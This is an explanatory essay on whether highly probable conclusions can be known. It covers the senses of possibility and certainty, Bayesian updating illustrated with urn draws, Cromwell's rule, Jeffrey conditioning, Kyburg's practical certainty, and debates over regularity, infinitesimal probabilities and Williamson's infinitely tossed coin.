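# Can a Highly Probable Conclusion Be Known? Probability, Possibility and Certainty

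## How can a conclusion be very probable and still possibly false?

One of the oldest problems in epistemology, the study of knowledge, evidence and rational belief, concerns conclusions that have strong evidence behind them but no guarantee of truth. Most of what people think they know is of this kind, such as that the train leaves at nine, that a friend is in France, or that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The evidence comes from timetables, letters, memories and other people's word, and each of these is sometimes wrong. Fallibilists hold that people can still know such things. Infallibilists hold that knowledge excludes any chance of error, so they must explain either why people know so little or why ordinary evidence is better than it seems.

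The words "possible", "probable" and "certain" each have more than one sense, which can make the dispute hard to follow. Many bad arguments switch from one sense of a word to another.

### What "possible" can mean

A statement is logically possible if it involves no contradiction. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his first *Enquiry* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume used this idea to distinguish relations of ideas from matters of fact. A person can establish relations of ideas, such as the truth that three times five equals half of thirty, by thought alone and cannot deny them without contradiction. But "the contrary of every matter of fact is still possible," Hume wrote. He gave the example that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Everyone expects this statement to be false, but anyone can understand it, and nobody can derive a contradiction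 from it. Hume also imagined a substance that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt.

Physical possibility is narrower than logical possibility. An event is physically possible if it is compatible with the laws of nature. Jumping to the Moon unaided is logically possible but physically impossible. Philosophers also discuss metaphysical possibility, which concerns how things could have been at all. According to Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, it has been the traditional focus of research into how people know about possibility.

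All these kinds concern how the world could have been, whatever anybody knows about it. Epistemic possibility concerns how the world may actually be, given what some person knows or has evidence for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* illustrates the difference with the sentence "Aristotle might not have been a philosopher," which can be read in either sense. It is true if it means that his life could have gone differently, since he could have become a fisherman. On the epistemic reading, it means that the evidence leaves open whether Aristotle in fact did any philosophy, which is false for anyone who has read him.

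Unlike logical possibility, epistemic possibility depends on information, so it varies between people and over time. A detective who learns that the butler was in the gazebo can rule him out as a suspect. Nothing about the crime has changed, but "it might have been the butler" is no longer true for her. Similarly, someone who has not seen his grandmother's itinerary can truly say that she may be in Venezuela, but a cousin who has heard that the trip fell through cannot. Philosophers disagree about whose information counts when one person says "might" and a bystander knows better.

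### Probability comes in degrees

Logical possibility has no degrees, because a statement either involves a contradiction or does not. Suppose somebody has tossed a fair coin and covered it with a hand. We can deny both "this coin landed heads" and "the sun will rise tomorrow" without contradiction, so it is logically possible that either is false. But the first has a probability of 1/2, while the second has a probability very close to 1.

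The conclusion "At least one of the next twenty tosses will land tails" is false only if all twenty land heads, which has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. With a hundred tosses, the probability of all heads is below 1 in 10³⁰. It is still logically possible that every toss lands heads, just as it is with a single toss.

Probability here means evidential probability, which measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a statement on a scale from 0 to 1. The covered coin has already landed heads or tails, so the probability of 1/2 reflects the evidence of somebody who has not looked. Anyone who has peeked has different evidence. In *Of Probability*, Hume held a similar view about chance in general. He thought that there is no chance in the world, but that our ignorance of causes affects our beliefs just as chance would. Quantum physics has since given reason to doubt that there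 is no chance in the world, though the coin example doesn't depend on it. Hume imagined a die with one figure on four of its six sides and another figure on the remaining two. The first figure is more likely to turn up, with a probability of 2/3. If the die had a thousand sides and only one were different, the probability of the common figure would be 999/1,000 and we would expect it much more steadily, but the odd side could still come up.

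A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a statement, on the same scale. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty*, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring it by betting behaviour. If someone regards 80 cents as the fair price of a bet that pays a dollar if the statement is true, that person's credence is 0.8. Credence may not match the evidence. A gambler who has seen red come up ten times in a row on a fair roulette wheel may be 90 per cent confident that black is next, when the evidence supports a figure a little under one half.

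### What "certain" can mean

A statement is objectively certain if it could not have been false. "All bachelors are unmarried" is objectively certain, but "it is raining in Paris" is not, even when it is true.

Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, calls psychological certainty "subjective certainty" and defines it as the highest degree of confidence that a statement is true. It requires no evidence. Moon's overview, *Certainty*, gives the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good reason to think so.

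Epistemic certainty is the highest standing that a statement can have on a person's evidence, leaving no rational room for doubt. English grammar gives a rough guide to which sense of "certain" a speaker means. Saying that someone is certain of something usually conveys conviction, as Beddor (2020) points out in *New Work for Certainty*, whereas "it is certain that the bomb went off at noon" implies that the evidence is good. Evidence can also make something certain without producing conviction. For example, Fred's evidence might make it certain that some vaccines are safe while Fred remains unpersuaded.

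Philosophers disagree about how much evidence certainty requires. In one of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Peter says it is certain that John is not sick, because the doctor told him so. People often talk this way. By the strict definition, Peter is probably overstating, since doctors do misdiagnose. Philosophers who defend his claim tend to argue that the standard for "certain" depends on the conversation.

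### Necessary but uncertain, certain but not necessary

A person can be epistemically certain of something that is not objectively certain, that is, something that did not have to be true. Descartes's existence was contingent, since he would not have existed if his parents had never met. Yet he could not be wrong whenever he considered the statement "I exist", because he had to exist in order to consider it. In the *Meditations* he imagined a supremely powerful deceiver and concluded that even this being could not make him nothing so long as he thought he was something. Only Descartes could have this certainty about his existence. Everyone else who believes that he existed relies on books and records, so for them it is only very well supported.

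The case is a problem for one natural definition of certainty, that a belief is certain if it could not have been false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) observes, this cannot mean that the thing believed is necessarily true, because "I exist" would then not count as certain. A natural repair is to require that the thinker's grounds guarantee the belief's truth, but then the belief's certainty depends on the grounds, and what makes them certain still has to be explained.

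Long multiplication is an example of the opposite case. Suppose someone works out 4,817 × 2,936 once, by hand, in a hurry, and gets 14,142,712. The answer is right, and would be right in any circumstances, but she still shouldn't be certain of it. If she makes a mistake in about one long multiplication out of twenty, a reasonable probability for her answer, before she checks it, is around 0.95. If she had lost a carry and written 14,142,612, her answer would have been mathematically impossible, but at that moment it would still have been epistemically possible for her, and rather probable.

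That figure of 0.95 does not fit easily with standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Philosophers usually treat arithmetical truths the same way. The theory describes a reasoner who never makes arithmetic mistakes. One way round this is to base the probability on the track record of the method that produced the belief. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls crude, if a process has yielded true beliefs 90 per cent of the time, its next belief has a probability of 0.9, even if that belief is a necessary truth.

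Hume wrote in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* that the rules of arithmetic are infallible but the people who apply them are not. Merchants do not rely on the certainty of numbers, or on the accountant's skill alone, but lay out their accounts in a way that gives extra security. A mathematician becomes more confident in a new proof each time he checks it, more confident still when his friends approve, and most confident when the learned world agrees.

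Hume then argued that we must correct each estimate of our own reliability with another, and that one with a third, until no confidence remains. This step is much weaker, because a second look at our reliability can raise confidence as easily as lower it, and it raises the confidence of Hume's own mathematician. Hume conceded that nobody sincerely believes the sceptical conclusion, and Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument*, notes that Hume left the whole argument out of the later *Enquiry*.

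### "But it is still possible"

These distinctions help explain what is wrong with a common reply to strong evidence. Suppose a laboratory tells a man that a child is his, and that the odds against so close a genetic match with an unrelated man are a hundred million to one. He replies that it is still possible he is not the father.

The man is right that he might not be the father, but that gives him very little reason to doubt that he is. If he means that he could deny being the father without contradiction, the same is true of any factual claim, including the claim that the sun will rise and his own theory that the match is a coincidence. This cannot count against one factual claim in particular. If he means that the evidence leaves some chance of error, the size of that chance matters, and he has just heard that it is tiny. He should be nearly sure that he is the father, and if he believes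 otherwise because the chance of error is not zero, he is treating odds of a hundred million to one as if they were even.

A conclusion can be beyond doubt even though it is logically possible that it is false. Hume held both that the contrary of every matter of fact is possible and that some matters of fact are beyond doubt. In a footnote to *Of Probability*, he remarked that Locke's division of all arguments into demonstrative and probable makes it "only probable" that all men must die or that the sun will rise tomorrow. To stay closer to common use, he proposed a third class, "proofs", meaning arguments from experience that leave no room for doubt.

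The man in the laboratory has a better reply, which is that he might have an identical twin. The odds of a hundred million to one assumed an unrelated man, and an ordinary paternity test is almost useless for telling identical twins apart. The samples might also have been mixed up. Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes this point with an invented election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Someone with no other information should be much less confident than that, because a bug in the program or a muddled assumption is far more likely than one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is worthless, and that without it the race looks even. The incumbent's chance is then 0.99 × 0.999999999 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.995. The remaining doubt is one in two hundred, about five million times what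 the model allowed, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is worthless.

Some people arguing online about whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world put the risk as low as one in 10²⁵. They noted that cosmic rays constantly produce similar collisions. The physicists Giddings and Mangano found a gap in this reasoning. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass harmlessly through the Earth, while one made in the collider might not. This gave people a specific reason to say that the conclusion might be wrong. Giddings and Mangano then reached the same reassuring conclusion through a more complicated argument about white dwarf stars.

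Alexander allows an exception for lotteries. If Bob holds one ticket in a billion, the possibility that we have misunderstood the lottery does not improve his chances, since a crooked draw is no more likely to favour him than anybody else. The probability that he will lose stays extremely high even after allowing for error.

### Which of these does knowledge need?

It is still an open question whether the man in the laboratory *knows* that he is the father. The mere possibility of error is a poor reason for him to doubt it, but it could be a reason not to call his belief knowledge, if knowledge requires more than a very well-supported true belief.

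Plato and Aristotle thought that only necessary truths could be known in the fullest sense, and the idea of a science of contingent things took hold only with the Scientific Revolution. Few would now defend so strict a limit, which would exclude even "I exist". It also seems doubtful that knowledge requires complete conviction. Moon recounts Colin Radford's 1966 story of Jean, who once learned some English history, has forgotten learning it, and gives correct answers in a quiz while thinking he is guessing. Radford counted this as knowledge, though most philosophers who replied disagreed. It is easier to accept that a cautious person may know something and remain slightly unsure of it.

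Epistemic certainty is a more serious candidate for a condition on knowledge, since "I know that it will rain, but it is not certain that it will" sounds close to a contradiction. But "she knows for certain" seems to add something to "she knows". And if certainty is as rare as sceptics think, requiring it for knowledge would mean that people know almost nothing about the world around them.

That leaves high probability. Hume identified the difficulty with it when he tried to find the point at which a sum, as it gets longer, stops being knowledge and becomes mere probability. He could find no such point, and he thought knowledge and probability too different for one to change gradually into the other, since each "must be either entirely present, or entirely absent". But evidence accumulates gradually. Either some degree of support short of 1 is enough to turn a true belief into knowledge,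 or nothing short of 1 is enough, or knowledge depends on something that probability does not measure.

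## Can evidence ever make a hypothesis certain in Bayesian reasoning?

If knowledge requires probability 1, then people can know only what their evidence can raise to probability 1. Bayesian reasoning is the standard account of how evidence raises and lowers probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, epistemologists model states of opinion as probability functions and learning as updates to those functions.

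Evidence can make a hypothesis certain if it rules out every way the hypothesis could be false. Most evidence can only bring the probability of a hypothesis as close to 1 as anyone likes, and the usual answer to the question is that all evidence is like this. Much of the argument about certainty is about whether anybody ever has evidence of the first kind.

### Drawing balls from an urn

An urn holds 100 balls, and a fair coin toss decided their colors. If the coin landed heads, all 100 are black, and if it landed tails, 99 are black and one is white. A player who knows this wants to find out whether the hypothesis H, that all the balls are black, is true. Before she draws any balls, the probability of H is 1/2.

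The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the probability of a statement with the probability of its denial. A probability of 1/2 is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. Writing P(H | E) for the probability of H given the evidence E, Bayes' theorem in odds form is:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The posterior odds on the left are the odds of H given the evidence. They equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

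The player draws a ball, sees that it is black, puts it back and shakes the urn. A black ball was certain if H is true and had a 99 per cent chance if H is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. This raises the odds on H from 1 to about 1.01 and its probability from 0.5 to about 0.5025. Each further black ball multiplies the odds by 1/0.99. After 688 black balls in a row, the probability reaches 0.999. She needs about 229 more to reach 0.9999, and another 229 or so to reach 0.99999.

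No finite number of draws can raise her probability for H to 1. After n black draws it is 1/(1 + 0.99ⁿ), and 0.99ⁿ shrinks but never reaches 0. An urn with one white ball would produce 688 black draws in a row about once in a thousand tries. But a single white draw would lower the probability of H to 0, because that draw has probability 0 if H is true.

Things go differently if the player keeps each ball out after drawing it.

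| Black balls drawn in a row | Probability of H, returning each ball | Probability of H, keeping each ball out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.526 |
| 50 | 0.623 | 0.667 |
| 99 | 0.730 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.732 | 1 |
| 688 | 0.999 | – |

After 99 black balls only one remains, and the probability of H is 100/101. If the last ball is also black, the probability is 1, because an urn that held 100 balls and yielded 100 black ones had no white ball in it. The evidence now entails the hypothesis, whereas 688 draws with replacement could not make it certain. More generally, *Probability all the Way Up*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that updating turns probability into certainty only when the data logically exclude every alternative.

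### Why 0 and 1 are hard to leave

Bayes' theorem follows from the axioms of probability and relates probabilities that a person has at one time. Conditionalization is a further rule for how those probabilities should change. When she learns E and nothing else, her new probability for H should equal her old probability for H given E.

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E)

Its defenders argue for it separately. One argument is that someone who plans to update in any other way will be willing to accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

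Under conditionalization, a probability of 0 or 1 is permanent. If the prior odds are 0, they remain 0 whatever finite number multiplies them. If P(H) is 1, then not-H has probability 0, which can't rise either. Suppose the player had been certain from the start that all the balls were black and then drew a white one. The formula would require her to divide by her probability of drawing white, which was 0, so it would give no answer. Priors between 0 and 1 avoid this problem, but a low one takes more evidence to overcome. A player who started with a probability of one in a million for H would reach 0.999 after 2,062 black draws instead of 688.

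The British statistician Dennis Lindley held, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* explains, that one should never give probability 1 to anything that logic cannot demonstrate to be true, or probability 0 to anything that logic cannot show to be false. The rule is named after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 appealed to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". In a passage reproduced in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, Lindley advised decision-makers to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese", even if only one in a million. Otherwise, an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change their minds. If the samples were a billion times more probable on the cheese hypothesis than otherwise, a prior of one in a million would become odds of about a thousand to one in favour of cheese, but a prior of 0 would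 remain 0.

The urn example reaches certainty on the hundredth draw only because it breaks Cromwell's rule. The player gave probability 1 to the statement that the urn held exactly 100 balls, and she never doubted what she saw. If she allows one chance in a thousand that she would mistake a white ball for a black one, an urn with a white ball would give her 100 apparently black balls one time in a thousand. After emptying the urn, she should therefore put H at 1/1.001, or about 0.999, which is about what she would have reached after 688 draws with replacement.

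### Are 0 and 1 probabilities at all?

Some writers want to go further than Lindley. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, sets out a form of the theorem that takes the logarithm of the odds, so that evidence adds where it previously multiplied:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Odds are convenient to measure in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Even odds are 0 decibels, odds of 10 to 1 are 10 decibels, and odds of 1,000 to 1 are 30. Each black ball that the player draws and returns adds about 0.044 decibels, so 688 of them add about 30.

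On this scale, the distance between two degrees of confidence is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. On the ordinary probability scale, the step from 0.5 to 0.50009 is as long as the step from 0.9999 to 0.99999, but one black ball is more than enough evidence for the first, while the second takes about 229. Measured by evidence, probability 1 is infinitely far from any lower probability. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* states that nobody who starts short of infinite certainty can reach it through a finite number of observations involving finite probabilities. Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, much as infinity is not an integer.

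An obvious objection to excluding probabilities of 0 and 1 is that probability theory needs them. Its other rules rely on logical truths having a probability of 1. The probabilities of H and not-H add up to 1 because one or the other must be true, and the probability that two incompatible statements are both true is 0. The likelihood ratio for a black ball, 1/0.99, also uses a probability of 1, since a black ball is guaranteed if all the balls are black. Yudkowsky accepts that mathematicians would have to rederive many theorems without these values, and would like to see it done. But his warning against certainty doesn't depend on that work. Cromwell's rule keeps the warning while still allowing logical truths a probability of 1.

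The logarithms also show less than they seem to. Log-odds are another way of writing probabilities, and the infinite distance to 1 is the same fact as 0.99ⁿ never reaching 0. That fact holds for evidence that the alternative hypothesis could have produced. But when the player does not put the balls back, the first 99 draws give her 20 decibels of evidence, and the last, taken at face value, gives her infinitely many, because a black ball could not have come out of an urn whose only remaining ball was white. "Infinitely strong evidence" only means evidence that would be impossible if the hypothesis were false. To rule it out, one has to say that people can always be mistaken about what they have observed. That may well be true, but it is a claim about observers, and the choice of scale doesn't support it.

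### The certainty of the evidence

That claim causes trouble for conditionalization, which leaves nearly all hypotheses uncertain but makes all evidence certain. The probability of E given E is 1, so anyone who conditionalizes on E becomes certain of E. After 688 draws, the player still has some doubt about whether all the balls are black, but none about whether the fortieth draw was black. Cromwell's rule forbids this certainty, because the color of the fortieth ball is also a matter of fact about which she could have been wrong.

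Suppose she later sees the fortieth ball in daylight and finds that it is navy blue. Because she has already given probability 1 to "the fortieth ball was black", she cannot lower that probability by further conditionalizing.

She might do better to conditionalize on something safer, such as "the ball looked black to me". This helps with the navy ball, since it did look black. But she then needs a view about how often things that look black are black, and she could still misremember how the ball looked. Another response is to restrict what counts as evidence. Some versions of the rule apply only when E is true, so following them never makes anyone certain of a falsehood, and the British philosopher Timothy Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. Such restrictions rule out bad evidence, but they don't help someone who can't tell whether her evidence is good.

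In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the assumption behind all these repairs, that there is always some sentence for a person to conditionalize on. He wrote that the senses "are not telegraph lines" on which the world sends observation sentences. He took an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a record of an actor reading Shakespeare. You are sure that the actor is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you think the two are about equally likely. When you hear the voice, you become 90 per cent sure that it is Gielgud.

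Something definite in the sound justified the change, but few people could say what it was. A sentence that captured it would be so long that you would not recognise it if you read it. Jeffrey thought that most everyday recognition was like this, whether of faces, handwriting or the taste of familiar food. A person can have good reason to be fairly sure the voice is Gielgud's without being able to produce such a sentence.

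### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's alternative allows experience to change the probabilities of several statements without making any of them certain. Take a set of statements E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which must be true. If experience changes their probabilities directly, the new probability of any other statement H is:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E₁) × P_new(E₁) + P_old(H | E₂) × P_new(E₂) + …

The standard illustration is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. In the version in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Bayesian Modeling* (2023), the cloth has one of three colours, and its chance of selling depends only on its colour. The figures here are invented. A shopkeeper thinks that the cloth is green with probability 0.25, blue with 0.25 and violet with 0.5. She puts the chance of its selling at 0.8 if it is green, 0.5 if blue and 0.2 if violet, so that before looking she gives it a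 chance of 0.2 + 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.425. Then she sees it by candlelight. It looks green, though blue would look much the same in that light, and her probabilities become 0.7 for green, 0.2 for blue and 0.1 for violet. The new chance of a sale is:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.68

If she had conditionalized on "the cloth is green", she would have reached 0.8 and discarded her doubts about the colour. If one of the colours gets a new probability of 1, the other terms become zero and Jeffrey's rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization, which he regarded as a special case.

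The rule is correct only if the experience leaves the probability of H given each Eᵢ unchanged, a condition Jeffrey called rigidity. The shopkeeper learned about the cloth's colour by candlelight, but nothing about how well green cloth sells. If she had also seen a moth hole, the chance of selling the cloth if it was green would have fallen, and she could not have used her old figure of 0.8. Ordinary conditionalization requires both rigidity and full belief in the evidence. Jeffrey did not claim that either rule was always right.

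A harder question is where the new probabilities come from. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) gives an example in which the answer makes a large difference. One person in a hundred has a disease, and a test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 5 per cent of those who don't. A clear positive result gives a probability of disease of about 15 per cent, and a clear negative about 0.1 per cent. Suppose somebody reads the test in the dark and is 80 per cent sure that it is positive. By Jeffrey's rule, the probability of disease is 0.8 × 15 per cent + 0.2 × 0.1 per cent, or about 12 per cent. By Judea Pearl's rival method, it is only about 3 per cent.

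Jeffrey's rule takes "80 per cent sure" as the reader's final opinion, after she has taken everything into account, whereas Pearl's method takes it as the strength of the glimpse alone, a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of a positive result. Only about 6 per cent of tests come out positive, so the glimpse raises the probability of a positive result to about 20 per cent, and the probability of disease to about 3 per cent. Each answer is correct for its own reading of the figure, but applying Jeffrey's rule to a raw impression badly overstates the risk. Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct an opinion and Pearl's to improve one, and admits that this remains vague.

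Jonathan Weisberg's objection, which *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* discusses, is more serious. Somebody sees a tablecloth and becomes fairly confident that it is green. Later she learns that the lighting was tricky, which ought to reduce her confidence. But if the colour of the cloth and the state of the lighting were independent for her before she looked, as they normally would be, and she applies Jeffrey's rule to "green" and "not green", rigidity keeps them independent afterwards. Learning about the lighting then doesn't change her confidence that the cloth is green. She can avoid this by applying the rule to a finer set of statements, such as "green in normal light" and "green in tricky light", but she must then supply a new probability for each, and the rule doesn't help her choose them. So Jeffrey's rule removes the false certainty from the evidence, but it relies more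 on the user's judgment.

### Doing without knowledge

Jeffrey thought that opinions need not rest on certainties. In *Radical Probabilism*, Huttegger (2017) takes as his motto Jeffrey's remark that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots". *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes the position as denying both that there is an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world and that only learning a certainty can justify a change of belief.

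Jeffrey began his 1968 paper *Probable knowledge* by noting that its title seems contradictory. He also denied that knowledge is as important as philosophers generally think, and proposed relying on degrees of belief instead. The shopkeeper can decide how much to pay for the cloth from the 0.68 probability that it will sell, and asking whether she also knows that it will sell would not change her decision.

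Skyrms, in *Convergence in Radical Probabilism*, calls Jeffrey's view a form of fallibilism, but unlike most fallibilists Jeffrey was not defending knowledge. He did not say that a probability of 0.999 counts as knowledge, and on his view it matters little whether it does. Critics have asked how he could regard probabilities as subjective and still think some judgments better than others. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* defends his view against this objection and against the charge that decision theory, as he understood it, has no authority over what anyone ought to do.

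### Kyburg's complaint

In *Knowledge and Uncertainty*, a paper from the 1980s, the American philosopher Henry Kyburg argued that Bayesians can represent having knowledge, by assigning a statement probability 1, but have no formal way to represent acquiring it. His reason was that P(S | E), the probability of a statement S given evidence E, cannot be 1 unless P(S) is already 1.

This is false as it stands. The player who kept the balls out gave H a probability of 1/2 at the start and 1 after the hundredth black ball. P(S | E) equals 1 whenever E has positive probability and "E and not-S" has probability 0, whatever the value of P(S). But a weaker claim is true. Conditionalizing on E can raise the probability of S to 1 only if the person was already certain that S is true if E is. The player was certain of this from the start, because if all 100 balls drawn from an urn of 100 are black, none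 is white.

So Kyburg's complaint fails where the evidence entails the conclusion, but holds where the conclusion goes beyond the evidence, provided that the person has not ruled out in advance every way the evidence could mislead. Most conclusions that interest people, including scientific laws, forecasts and diagnoses, go beyond the evidence. Conditionalization also takes E as given, so it doesn't explain how E came to be known. Jeffrey's rule makes certainty rarer still, because the new probability of H is a weighted average that reaches 1 only if H was certain given each Eᵢ that still has any weight.

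Kyburg also rejected the remedy of treating any probability close to 1 as certainty. If 0.99 is close enough, then 459 independent statements that each have a probability of 0.99 all count as certain. But the probability that they are all true is below 0.01, so by the same standard it is also certain that at least one is false.

His own proposal uses two sets of statements. One contains the evidence, and the other, the "practical corpus", contains whatever is sufficiently probable on that evidence. The threshold depends on the stakes. If Sam and Sally have $100 each, are betting with each other and have no change, the longest odds they can offer are 99 to 1, so a probability above 0.99 is a practical certainty for them. By that standard, "all the balls are black" enters the practical corpus at the 458th black draw with replacement, so the player comes to accept it at a definite moment. New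 evidence can also remove statements from the corpus. Someone who learns that Tweety is a bird may accept that Tweety can fly, but must drop this on learning that Tweety is an ostrich.

Two statements can each belong to the practical corpus even when their conjunction is not probable enough to be included, which many philosophers would consider a serious drawback. Jeffrey could also ask what the player gains at the 458th draw that she lacked at the 457th, when the probability of H has risen only from 0.98998 to 0.99008. Kyburg would answer that people cannot weigh every possibility in every decision and have to take some things for granted. But nothing in his scheme needs a probability of 1, not even the evidence, which only has to be very unlikely to be wrong. He has given up the idea that knowing something means giving it probability 1, and this makes his original complaint much weaker,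 because a Bayesian could adopt a threshold too.

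## Does probability 1 rule out every possibility of error?

In the urn game, a player who draws 100 black balls without putting any back reaches probability 1, and by then no white ball is left that could make her wrong. Probability 1 leaves no possibility of error in that game because the urn has only finitely many balls. With infinitely many possible outcomes, a statement can have probability 1 and still be false.

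### A dart and an endless run of heads

Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a line one metre long. It has a 1/100 chance of landing in the one-centimetre stretch around the midpoint, and a 1/n chance of landing in a stretch around the midpoint that takes up 1/n of the line. The midpoint lies inside all these stretches, so the probability of hitting it exactly can't be more than 1/n, however large n is. The only real-number probability that meets this condition is 0.

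Each point, including the midpoint, has probability 0 of being hit, but the dart has to land on one of them. "The dart will miss the midpoint" therefore has probability 1, even though the dart could hit the midpoint.

When every outcome has probability 0, each one seems impossible, yet one of them is certain to occur, as Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2011) remark in *Non-Archimedean Probability*. Standard probability theory, which follows Kolmogorov's axioms, avoids a contradiction because it allows infinitely many probabilities to be added only when the outcomes can be arranged in a numbered list. No such list contains all the points on a line. Mathematicians say that an event with probability 1 will happen "almost surely", but Benci and colleagues complain that this leaves it vague how probable "almost surely" is.

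Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin forever. The probability that the first n tosses all land heads is (1/2)ⁿ. An endless run of heads has to begin with n heads for every n, so its probability can't exceed any of these numbers. They approach 0 as n grows, so its probability is 0. "The coin will land tails at least once" therefore has probability 1, but no particular toss has to land tails. Every other infinite sequence also has probability 0, including the one the coin actually produces.

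If someone drew balls from an urn forever, returning each one, and saw only black balls, her probability for "all the balls are black" would reach 1. But an urn with one white ball could have produced the same draws.

*Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) uses the exact value of a physical constant as a more realistic example than an infinitely sharp dart or an endless series of coin tosses. Measurements leave a range of values open, and a physicist can divide that range into as many equally likely intervals as she likes, so the probability of any exact value is below 1/n for every n. One of those values may still be correct. The example would fail under a physical theory on which no quantity has an infinitely precise value, but nobody is certain that such a theory is true.

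### Regularity and the case for it

Many philosophers regard these zeros as a defect. They accept regularity, which requires every possible statement to have a probability above 0. Only a statement that cannot be false can then have probability 1. Cromwell's rule is practical advice based on the same idea.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1980 that anyone who gave a possible statement probability 0 would stubbornly refuse to believe it, whatever the evidence. Brian Skyrms added an argument from betting. Someone who gives an endless run of heads probability 0 should think $0 is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. She should then be willing to give such tickets away, though she might lose a dollar on each and cannot gain anything. A simpler reason for regularity is that a possible event is more likely than a contradiction and so should have a higher probability.

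Easwaran answers that a full description of a person's opinions includes both her probabilities and the set of possibilities she has not ruled out. An endless run of heads occurs in one of these possibilities and a contradiction is true in none, so the two differ even if both have probability 0. This also explains why she should keep her tickets. When the expected gain from giving them up is exactly zero, she can take into account that she might lose by it and cannot gain.

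A probability of 0 does not have to be permanent either. It is permanent if people calculate P(H | E) by dividing by P(E), which they cannot do when P(E) is 0. Karl Popper and others instead treated conditional probability as basic. On this approach, someone who learns that the dart hit either the midpoint or the left-hand end can give each a probability of 1/2, even though both started at 0.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

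Defenders of regularity want a positive number smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. No real number meets this condition, but in the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson showed that there are larger number systems, the hyperreals, that obey the same rules of arithmetic and contain such numbers, called infinitesimals.

Easwaran explains the proof, which starts with every true sentence of a suitable formal language about the real numbers. It then introduces a new name c and adds the sentences "c is greater than 0" and "c is less than K" for each positive real number K. Any finite selection of these sentences is true if c names a small enough positive real number. By a theorem of logic, if every finite selection can be true together, the whole collection can be too. In a system where they are all true, c is an infinitesimal.

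Skyrms and Lewis proposed giving infinitesimal probabilities to outcomes such as a dart hitting a particular point. Bernstein and Wattenberg had shown in 1969 that every point on a line can consistently receive the same infinitesimal probability. In the theory of Benci and colleagues, an event has probability 1 only if it includes every possible outcome. The probability that an endlessly tossed coin lands tails at least once is then infinitesimally less than 1, and probability 1 again rules out every possibility of error.

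Infinitesimals do not remove the stubbornness that worried Lewis, however. P(H | E) can't exceed P(H)/P(E), so if P(H) is infinitesimal and P(E) is an ordinary positive number, P(H | E) is still infinitesimal. As Easwaran points out, only evidence with an infinitesimal probability could make such a hypothesis likely.

### Williamson's coin

In *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* (2007), Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals cannot help in the case of the coin. In his example, somebody tosses a fair coin once a second forever, and each toss is independent of the others. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss from the second onwards lands heads.

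1. Every toss lands heads only if toss 1 does and all the later tosses do too. The tosses are independent, so x = y/2.
2. The run from toss 2 is an endless run of tosses with the same coin at the same intervals. It differs from the full run only in starting a second later, which should not affect its probability. So y = x.
3. Therefore x = x/2, which is true only if x = 0.

Allowing infinitesimals does not change the result, because half of a positive infinitesimal is a smaller infinitesimal. To support step 2, Williamson imagined another fair coin, first tossed at the same moment as toss 2 of the first coin. Its chance of landing heads every time should be x, because the starting time makes no difference. It should also be y, because from that moment the two coins are tossed in parallel.

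Defenders of regularity reject step 2. Howson (2016) argues in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins* that Williamson overlooked that only one infinite sequence has heads throughout, while two have heads from toss 2 onwards, one beginning with heads and the other with tails. If all sequences have the same infinitesimal probability, then y = 2x, which agrees with step 1. A theory of infinitesimal probabilities in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) also implies that starting one toss later doubles the probability of all heads.

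In *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, Parker replies that Williamson was comparing physical events, toss by toss, not sets of sequences. Toss 1 could have landed either way, but its outcome is not part of the run that follows. Parker compares this to winning the lottery, which is not two events just because the winner might or might not have tuna for lunch. He also derives step 2 from the general premises that the laws of physics are the same at all times and that the chance of an event depends only on those laws and on local circumstances.

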